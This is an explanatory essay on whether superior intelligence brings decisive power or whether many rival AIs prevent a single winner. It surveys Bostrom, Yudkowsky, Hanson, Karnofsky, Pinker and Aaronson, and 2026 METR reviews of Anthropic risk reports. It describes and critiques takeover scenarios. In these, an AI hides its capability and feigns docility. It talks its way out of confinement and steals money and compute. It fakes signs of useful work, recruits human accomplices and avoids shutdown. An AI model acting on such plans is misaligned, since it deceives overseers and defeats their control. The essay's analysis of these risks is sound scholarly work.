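# Does Superior Intelligence Bring Decisive Power, or Do Many Capable AIs Prevent a Single Winner?

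## What is being disputed

People who study advanced AI disagree about how much power a machine far cleverer than any human would have. Some expect that the first such machine, or the company or state in charge of it, could take control of the world. Others think that intelligence gives much less power than that, or that many capable AIs will coexist and none will be able to overpower the rest. The argument began as speculation among mathematicians, philosophers and economists. By 2026 it had reached government policy and the safety reports that AI companies publish about their own models.

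### The basic terms

In this dispute, intelligence means skill at working out which actions will achieve a goal. A doctor who infers from a few odd symptoms which drug will cure a patient shows intelligence. The drug itself and the patient's willingness to swallow it are not part of that intelligence. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, even against resistance. A government has power when it collects a tax from people who would rather keep the money.

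A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine that no human can beat does not qualify, because a superintelligence would also have to outdo the best chemists, programmers, negotiators and generals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would handle most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The paper suggests that superintelligence might be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond frogs.

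Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a system that matched a competent engineer in March might outclass every research laboratory on Earth by June. A slow takeoff would take years. In either case, the most advanced developer or AI has some lead over the next, which people measure in months or as a ratio of capability. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, can shorten a lead.

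The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. No historical case clearly fits. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, considered the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a possible example. One commenter thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was still weakened. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project could not easily have achieved the same domination.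 Her point matters for AI because the actor with the lead may be one company or one program.

The holder of such an advantage may choose not to use it. If the holder does use it, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether an AI, a state or a group. A world government with the only army would be a singleton, unlike the United Nations. A singleton need not be tyrannical. One of Grace's commenters imagined one that blocked catastrophes and otherwise left people alone.

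Loosely, a unipolar outcome has one dominant actor, as the Mediterranean had under the early Roman emperors. A multipolar outcome has several actors, none able to overrule the rest, like the five great powers of Europe after 1815. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending with a given technology is cheaper and more likely to succeed. For example, castle walls favoured defenders until siege cannon shifted the balance towards attackers.

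### Three questions that people run together

The question of how much power superior intelligence brings would arise even if only one AI existed. A superintelligence with a perfect design for a factory would still need to get the factory built. Rendall and colleagues, who take the prospect of AI dominance seriously, report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Some analysts also fear that a superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding every hidden submarine and missile launcher, or by building an impenetrable missile shield. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

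Whether one actor could get far enough ahead depends on its position relative to others, so a person can be sure that intelligence brings enormous power and still doubt that anyone will have much more of it than their rivals. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate for a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would command about a trillion dollars' worth of effort, which is less than the world's militaries have. A ten-thousandfold rise would still leave it with a modest fraction of world output. Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can steal or gain control of the armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with large-scale theft. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast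 change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The contrary view rests on a feedback loop, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes. Once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are. The leader has the best ones, so it improves fastest and any gap can only widen. Even a small lead at that point would become impossible to close. The argument holds only if followers cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has, and that is a large assumption. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

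Another disputed question is whether humans keep control if no single actor wins. An outcome can be multipolar even if none of the actors is human, so it is not necessarily safe. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of routes by which people might permanently lose control. At one end, a single AI cooperates for a while and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. The gradual route does not require a single winner, just as horses lost their place in transport without any one carmaker defeating the others.

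### Who the winner would be

"Winning" is ambiguous too, since the winner might be a group of people who command an AI or an AI that acts for itself. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, partly along this line. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority, and its operators will keep the AI under control. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and scale of the coming change, but think the operators will fail to control the AI and that humanity will then die out or permanently lose its say in the future. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work humans now do but gives nobody the means to prevail over everyone else.

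The scheme shows clearly how much the dominance and extinction camps have in common. Both say that superintelligence brings decisive power, but they disagree about who will hold it. The scheme is less good at placing someone who expects AI both to transform the world and to be spread among many rivals, because its only category without a winner is for people who expect no radically new capabilities. The authors say that the boundaries between categories are porous and that many experts hedge between them, but much of the case against a single winner comes from people who hold this unplaced view.

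For anyone outside the winning group, it may matter less than it seems whether humans or an AI wins. Rendall and colleagues use terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped control, it could take the top position. The usual worry is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

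The two kinds of winner can also be hard to tell apart. Grace's commenters argued over whether Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each, held a decisive strategic advantage. Sceptics pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and the many local rebels who joined them. Some years later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy, and it would become clear who was in charge only when the fighting ended. His answer is a good warning about what to look for, but it does not refute the sceptics' historical point, because a conquest that needed allies and an epidemic is poor evidence of what intelligence can do alone.

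### From Good to Bostrom

The dispute began with the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces later talk of a "singularity" to this paper.

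Good believed that building the machine would take a better understanding of human thought, and the paper offers a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning. AI developers have mostly taken a different approach. This doesn't affect the argument about self-improvement, which depends only on machines becoming good at designing machines. The argument leaves open whether the intelligence explosion would happen in one place or everywhere.

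The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, debated this question at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build an AI able to improve itself, and that this AI might surpass the rest of the world before anyone else caught up. Hanson expected growth to be widespread, as it had been in the industrial economy, with many firms and machines improving together by trading with and borrowing from one another. Neither persuaded the other, and Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper has a section on local versus distributed explosions and presents the whole subject as an open problem.

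Grace later explained the difficulty by analogy with investment. People who invest money get more money, which they can invest again, and the result is steady growth. Grace asked why reinvesting intelligence to make more intelligence should produce a sudden jump instead. One reader answered that modern investment looks steady only from inside a modern economy, and would look explosive to a premodern society. This is a fair reply about speed, but it gives little support to the idea of a local explosion, since industrial growth did not stay inside one firm.

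Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas in the form that most later writers accept or attack. It argues that a fast takeoff would probably give the front-runner a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to form a singleton. Grace noticed a complication early. Bostrom describes a "crossover" point, after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before that point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI.

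### Why it matters now

In 2014 nobody could test much of this. Since then, AI has quickly gained the relevant abilities. Amadori and colleagues cite research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showing that AI could complete tasks about 30 seconds long without help in March 2023 and tasks 15 minutes long by February 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models are improving fast at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Such results measure what models can do on set tasks, not power.

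How alarming they are depends on the old dispute, as another METR document shows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions.

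A year before, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also counted limited capabilities among the reasons for judging the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low. Such reassurance is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on what each further step in capability would let a model do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access to company data, again found catastrophic risk low. But it also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, the process on which the feedback-loop argument relies.

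Companies and governments are making decisions about AI before these questions are settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a run of misalignment incidents, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want AI development as a whole to slow down. She also calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to seize control. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. They warn that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded.

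The two sides part on five points, and evidence bears on each of them:

1. How much does extra intelligence improve forecasting, persuasion and scientific discovery, and where do the gains run out?
2. Can weaker opponents defeat a smarter one, through numbers, resources or a better starting position?
3. How large a lead could one developer or one AI hold, and for how long?
4. Could the holder of a lead turn it into control over others who resist?
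5. Would rival AIs restrain one another, or would they join forces against the humans who rely on them?

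## The case that the first superintelligence could take control

The oldest argument that a superintelligence could take control starts from the power intelligence has given humans. Yudkowsky, who founded the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes it in *The Power of Intelligence*. He imagines the world five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species seemed likely to win. Human ancestors had none of these weapons, and their bodies were too weak to break a tree and too cool to melt metal. The idea that such animals would one day build nuclear weapons and rewrite DNA would have seemed ridiculous.

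Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is the source of other kinds of power, in reply to sceptics who often say that it is no match for a gun or ask where an AI would get money. People invented guns, and money exists only because people imagined it and go on believing in it. Charisma, which people like to contrast with intelligence, also comes from the brain. He thinks the word "intelligence" misleads because it brings to mind a chess champion with poor social skills, when the right comparison is between any human and any other animal. If he is right, the distinction between intelligence and resources holds at any given moment but weakens over time, because a clever enough agent can work out how to get the resources it lacks. Bostrom makes the same kind of comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

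The AI researcher François Chollet objected that exceptional intelligence cannot bring exceptional power, because people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that humans differ very little from one another. Because sexual reproduction shuffles genes, a new mental ability that needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for natural selection to favour the separate genes. On this argument, Einstein cannot have had much complicated mental machinery that other people lack. Inferring the limits of AI from the cleverest human would be like inferring from the cleverest chimpanzee that nobody could ever walk on the Moon.

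That is a good answer to Chollet because it shows how little human geniuses reveal about the upper limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show how much power extra intelligence brings. Yudkowsky relies on the gap between humans and chimpanzees to show that, but humans also have something else that chimpanzees mostly lack.

### Brains or culture

Humans inherit tools and know-how from earlier generations. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture in its own right, not as a by-product of intelligence, and that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. He says tools and cooking made it more valuable to be a good learner, which favoured bigger brains, and people with bigger brains then added to the shared know-how. Without that know-how, he argues,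 an individual human is not much more intelligent than an ape. Neanderthals had bigger brains than modern humans but did not come to dominate the planet.

Isaac Strain's 1854 expedition into the forests of Darien, in Panama, illustrates the point. Strain's men had human brains, ample supplies and strong motivation, but they could not make fishhooks or canoes, or tell which fruits were safe to eat. The Cuna people had prospered there for centuries, as had howler monkeys.

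The writer David Chapman applies this to AI. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and began to accumulate powerful technologies only in the last few thousand, apparently through cultural evolution. He also says that a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the Industrial Revolution. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), says that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable rise in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to humans as humans stand to mice, but Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

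Part of this dispute is about who should get credit for a tool. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool use and intelligence*, a written conversation, one participant proposes using "intelligence" only for innate cognitive ability and calling the ability to achieve goals "power". The other participant, on this reading, sees a gun as part of an environment that makes its owner's intelligence more effective. The first would rather credit the billions of people, past and present, whose work made the gun possible. An AI's power would then depend on how much of that work it could use or replace.

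In defense of the chimpanzee comparison, one of Grace's readers noted that Stone Age humans spread across the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did, so Chapman's claim that the two were equally powerful is too strong. But another reader credited the spread to stone tools, clothing and fire, all of which people learn about from other people, so the spread does not settle whether brains or culture mattered more.

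Yudkowsky also appeals to the evolution of the brain. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they should stop growing when the benefit of a little more brain no longer outweighs the extra energy it needs. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so he infers that extra brain was becoming more valuable, presumably because the mental "software" running on it was improving. Henrich's theory predicts the same growth because good learners gain more when there is more to learn, so the growth isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

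Yudkowsky's best-known reply uses the board game Go. Human skill at Go is a good example of accumulated culture, since it draws on a vast record of past games and on masters who train children. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed that skill after three days of playing against itself, without any human games or teaching. Yudkowsky asks why an AI could not do the same with scientific reasoning. One reason is that AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of its world and learned the result of each game immediately, while a biologist has neither advantage. The example shows that a machine can do without human culture when it can simulate the whole problem, but it doesn't show how many important problems can be simulated that way.

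Chollet also cited children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language as evidence that human intelligence comes largely from society. Yudkowsky replies that the brain's visual system also develops poorly without visual input. Light was always present, so evolution had no reason to build a brain that could manage without it. Human company was always present too, he argues, so the fate of these children does not show how much information society supplies.

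The most important reply accepts most of what Henrich says but argues that it makes AI look more formidable. If humans owe their power to their ability to store and pass on knowledge, something much better at both could be more powerful still. Grace suggested as much in 2014, and language models have since learned from more text than any person could read. Software can also be copied along with everything it has learned, so new copies don't have to start from scratch as babies do.

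Others who accept Henrich's account draw the opposite conclusion. The great change, they argue, was the step from accumulating no culture to accumulating some, and it can happen only once. On this view, an AI that accumulated knowledge somewhat faster than people would join the existing human economy and make it grow faster. It would have no reason to found a separate civilisation, as humans in effect did among the apes. This argument is convincing for an AI slightly better than people, but much less so for one that could do a century's research in a year. Yudkowsky thinks that sort of speed is possible even with obstacles. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but they could do no new physics or biology experiments, AI progress might still be fifty times as fast.

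Given Henrich's objection, we can't conclude that an AI would control the planet just because it had a better brain. The remaining question is whether one AI, or one group of AIs, could accumulate useful knowledge faster than everyone else put together.

### Bostrom's route from software to control

Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and calls outstanding ability at any of them a "superpower". He uses these tasks instead of test scores because, he says, knowing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 wouldn't tell us what it could actually do.

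| Superpower | What it would let an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, escape, take over infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
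| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

An AI would not need all six at the start. One that excelled at AI research could give itself the others, and one that excelled at strategy might get its programmers to improve it. A machine that started out good at mathematics and programming but socially inept could therefore gain social skills and become dangerous.

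However, Grace explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could out-hack everyone else on Earth combined would obviously be dangerous. Most of the difficulty is in reaching that level, and Bostrom relies on the intelligence explosion to explain how an AI could do so.

His takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, though people still do most of the work. Second, the seed AI becomes better at AI design than its makers and improves rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If it is confined to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet or finds a security flaw. It earns or steals money, buys computing power, and gets people or automated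 laboratories to do physical work for it. Finally, it acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy, perhaps by striking at humanity with a weapon it has already spread around the world. It might instead ignore humans and destroy their habitat by covering the planet with its own factories and power plants.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and he illustrates covert preparation with a scenario of Yudkowsky's. An AI learns to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them to someone the AI has paid, tricked or blackmailed. That person mixes the vials, and the proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this machine to build better ones. Only the protein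 design and the later engineering require superhuman skill, since human swindlers already fool people on the internet every day.

The scenario is a serious answer to anyone who thinks software can't hurt people because it has no body. Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. He says any scenario people think of therefore sets only a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could succeed. But that is true only if the scenario would work, and nobody has shown that an AI with no laboratory of its own could get an untried molecular machine to work from a few vials in a stranger's kitchen.

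Bostrom also stipulates that the AI would not adopt a plan so poor that present-day humans could see why it would fail. This rules out the foolish plans that machines follow in many films. But the stipulation also makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can answer a flaw in any plan by saying that the AI would have chosen a different one, which assumes that a plan without fatal flaws exists.

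Bostrom's scenario assumes that the superintelligence has no peers and that humans have not prepared effective safety measures. Both conditions matter a great deal for the dispute about many AIs. Bostrom distinguishes power over other agents, which depends on relative ability, from power over nature. He thinks a patient and careful agent with no opponents could eventually develop every useful technology and colonise much of the reachable universe from a fairly modest starting point, which humanity may already have passed. The main obstacle to such an agent is other agents, so an argument that leaves them out at the start omits much of the problem.

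### Why an AI might act where people held back

During the American atomic monopoly, which ended in 1949, Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike, but the US government did neither. Bostrom argues that much of what restrains people with such an advantage might not restrain an AI.

People value additional resources less as they acquire more. Someone with a comfortable fortune will rarely stake all of it on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will rarely risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. An AI whose goal was to have as much of something as possible might accept such bets. One of Grace's readers applied this to the period when only the United States had atomic weapons. Given even odds of dominating the world or being destroyed, the United States would probably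 have refused to gamble, but an AI without moral rules or risk aversion might have accepted.

People also obey moral rules, settle for results that are good enough, and behave as their social role demands. An AI might have none of these habits. People know that revolutions often succeed and still fail to deliver what their leaders promised. An AI might foresee the aftermath of taking power well enough to be less afraid of it.

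Conspirators also have to worry that their allies will turn on them, whereas a single unified AI would not. Suppose that a hundred people could seize power and that sixty of them agree to exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the remaining fifteen. Each of the hundred has reason to fear being excluded, so they may all prefer to keep the rules.

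The last restraint is the number of people that conquest by nuclear war would have killed, which would have been enormous even while only one country had the bomb. Bostrom imagines a country with technology so advanced that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. A leader who would never start a nuclear war might well be willing to do that. An AI that could persuade most of the world's population to disarm would not need the technology.

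Bostrom's points about motives show only what an AI might be like. AI developers try to give their models scruples and a willingness to accept correction, and an AI that had really acquired them would be restrained much as a person is. The argument about conspirators also depends on the AI being one unified agent, though a developer may run a very large number of copies with different tasks and information. The willingness to gamble that Bostrom describes could even make a takeover less likely to succeed. An AI that acted on a one-in-ten chance would usually fail, and people who survived the attempt would be much harder to surprise again. An AI that waited until it was nearly certain of success would be more dangerous, but it would also have to be cautious.

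### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the current version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, the chapter "We'd Lose" covers how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need technology that the laws of physics forbid.

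*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* treats intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen result. It compares intelligence with an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. If we define intelligence by what it does, we can ask whether a machine could take control without first deciding whether it truly thinks or feels.

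Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* argues that we can predict a superintelligence would reach its goal without being able to predict how. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. Its opponents can predict that it will win, but they would need equal skill to predict its moves. They think that the smarter a superintelligence acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will succeed.

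A chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without being able to predict any of the opponent's moves. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but no player can work out all of them. When the stronger player makes a move that looks like a mistake, the sensible conclusion is that it has a consequence the weaker player has not seen.

Outside chess, a winning method may depend on facts the loser has never heard of. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody at the time knew how pressure and temperature are related. So if humans can't think of a route to takeover, that is only weak evidence that none exists. He and Soares are right on this point, and demanding an exact plan is a poor objection.

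But people know that Stockfish wins because it has repeatedly beaten human players in games where both sides start with the same pieces. There is no such record for superintelligences against civilisations, and the two would not start with equal forces. Even Stockfish loses to a beginner if it starts with only a king, so nobody can be confident of the result without knowing that the position is winnable.

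Chess programs also complicate the picture of a superintelligence as an incomprehensible genius. According to *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, DeepMind's program AlphaZero would easily beat all the world's grandmasters even if they worked together and took a day over each move, yet most of its play agreed with what human experts already understood. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges and people do not, including "fortresses", where the weaker side has a defence that nothing can break through, and puzzles hundreds of moves deep that humans can solve because every move is forced. These examples partly support Yudkowsky and Soares's case, since they show that a machine can dominate without understanding everything better than its opponents, but they also show that a dominant machine can have blind spots.

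The book includes a detailed story in which an AI causes human extinction. *Resources for Part II* says that the story is not a prediction and that the future could go many other ways. This caution is justified, because a story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones happen, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true as told. Confidence that AI would cause extinction has to come from the number of different routes to it. That is reasonable if the routes are independent, but most of them require the AI to avoid detection for a long time and to gain control of physical equipment. A defence that prevented either would block many routes at once.

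According to a review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions unsettled: whether a misaligned AI's attempt to overthrow humanity would succeed, how hard it is to align an AI, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI could defeat humanity even if it isn't much smarter than a human. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he points out that training a model takes vastly more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

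His estimate uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared the computation that AI might need with what happens in brains and in evolution. Karnofsky supposes that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely arrives around 2036. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, meaning basic steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could then run:

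10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

It could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. With the central figure, the same training run would yield 30 million copies. Karnofsky points out that the report's central estimate for training is much higher than his, so using all its central figures would give more copies, though at a later date. If human-level AI arrives sooner and with less hardware, there will be fewer copies. In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive,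 Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His estimate is based on the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Every million instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei adds that slow software and the physical world might limit them.

Because it rests on these estimates, Karnofsky's argument avoids several objections to Bostrom. It would still hold if intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, if molecular machines were impossible, or if AI improved slowly. It also does not require one AI to be far ahead of the rest. But a group making up 6 per cent of the world's workers does not normally rule everyone else. Karnofsky calls the figure a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves,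 until there were billions of them with an economy as large as the human one. During that growth, they would depend on hardware and electricity that people could cut off.

Karnofsky takes this seriously and suggests how the AIs might protect themselves. They would behave well most of the time, as rebels do before a revolution, while companies put them to work throughout the economy and they looked for a headquarters where they would be safe from shutdown. Human allies, recruited with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, could buy land and servers in their own names. AIs that found security flaws in a company's systems could fake signs of useful work while using the servers for themselves. Once the AIs had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

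Limiting the number of AIs would not necessarily help. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has compared a world full of idle computing power to dry tinder. One escaped AI could rent servers there through a human accomplice and multiply. Each of these steps is possible, but none follows from the arithmetic, and a plan that involves thousands of accomplices, purchases and faked records could be discovered at many points.

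The argument also needs the AIs to act together, which Karnofsky openly assumes they will. Critics say that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance one another. He replies that if the AIs have different goals from humans and will cooperate, only their total strength against humans matters. But in his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He takes the game as evidence that human brains combine badly, because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. If so, 300 million human-level AIs would be far less formidable than one would expect from their number unless they worked together much better than people do. They might, since copies of one model could share information faster than people can talk. Karnofsky mentions that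 they could email one another, but they would still have to agree on a plan and hide it from anyone reading the messages.

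## The case that intelligence is not the same as power

A general objection to both Karnofsky's and Bostrom's scenarios is that intelligence can affect the world only through hands, machines, money and other people's cooperation, and whoever controls those things can withhold them. Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would need hardware, electricity and human allies before they could defeat anyone, and Bostrom's lone superintelligence would need someone to mix the contents of its vials.

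### One scale or many skills

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of the objection in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He finds fear of an AI takeover about as sensible as worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles. He says people who fear a takeover picture intelligence as a "wish-granting potion" that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and future computers will have even more of. They reason that because humans used their intelligence to tame or wipe out other species, a more intelligent machine would do the same to humans.

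Part of his complaint is that the picture confuses intelligence with desire. Natural selection gave humans both the ability to reason and a desire to dominate their rivals, but a designed machine could reason without having that desire. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the usual reply, which is that anyone who wants the world to be a certain way has a reason to control whatever would help. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but each project needs energy and there may not be enough for two. An AI might therefore seek power as a means to its goals, even if it had no desire for power itself.

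Pinker's other complaint is about the nature of intelligence, which he calls "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own know-how for pursuing some goal in some domain. He developed the idea in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, where he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, can depend on whether the team is trying to win or lose and whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

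Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. Suppose a computer simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would reach special relativity within hours and general relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, within a few days. If thousands of sped-up copies of Einstein, John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker could talk to one another, the original humans would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and carry them out. Aaronson concluded that if this is possible in principle, whether anyone can build a superintelligence is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

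Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was much less impressive on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he advised that only a world government could save mankind. Pinker was equally unimpressed by Bertrand Russell's support for a nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. A faster Einstein or Russell would have given the same advice sooner.

Pinker and Aaronson returned to the subject a month later. Psychologists use *g* for the general factor behind people's tendency to do well on many mental tests if they do well on one. The writer Sarah Constantin had asked why *g* should not continue beyond the human range. Pinker replied that it describes only how humans differ within their own narrow range. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but nobody can design a supercar by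 extrapolating the rating. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, asked him to imagine a mind as far above von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was above an average person. He argued that evolution was unlikely to have come anywhere near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and the scarcity of food all limited the human brain, and our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory.

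Aaronson had the stronger argument on this question, and developments since then have strengthened it. Pinker remarked in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3, then a leading language model, to answer email or write a legal brief except to show off. People now use a single model for both, and for programming and mathematics. Aaronson had said that the decade would test, among other things, whether AI could produce original mathematical proofs. In September 2026, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that AIs were solving major mathematical problems, even Millennium Problems, which had each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

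Mathematics is also the subject that depends least on anything besides thinking, since a proof doesn't require a laboratory or anyone's permission. The results are therefore strong evidence against Pinker's doubts about general ability, but almost none against his doubts about power.

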